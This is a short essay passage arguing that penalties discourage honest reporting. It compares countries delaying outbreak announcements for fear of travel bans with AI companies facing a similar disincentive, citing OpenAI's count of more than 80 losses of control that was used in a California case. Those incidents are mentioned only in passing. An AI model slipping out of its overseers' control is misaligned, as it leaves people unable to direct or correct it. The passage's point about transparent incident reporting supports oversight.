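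Governments have also penalised states that report honestly. During the Ebola epidemic, some countries imposed blanket travel bans that went beyond what WHO had recommended. A government that expects such a ban has a reason to delay announcing an outbreak. The Regulations are meant to limit this by requiring a country that goes further than WHO advises to justify its measures, and WHO can ask for its reasons. AI companies face a similar disincentive. OpenAI's count of more than 80 losses of control became part of California's public case against it. A company that had never counted such incidents would have had no number to give, just as a country that tested few people recorded few COVID-19 deaths.
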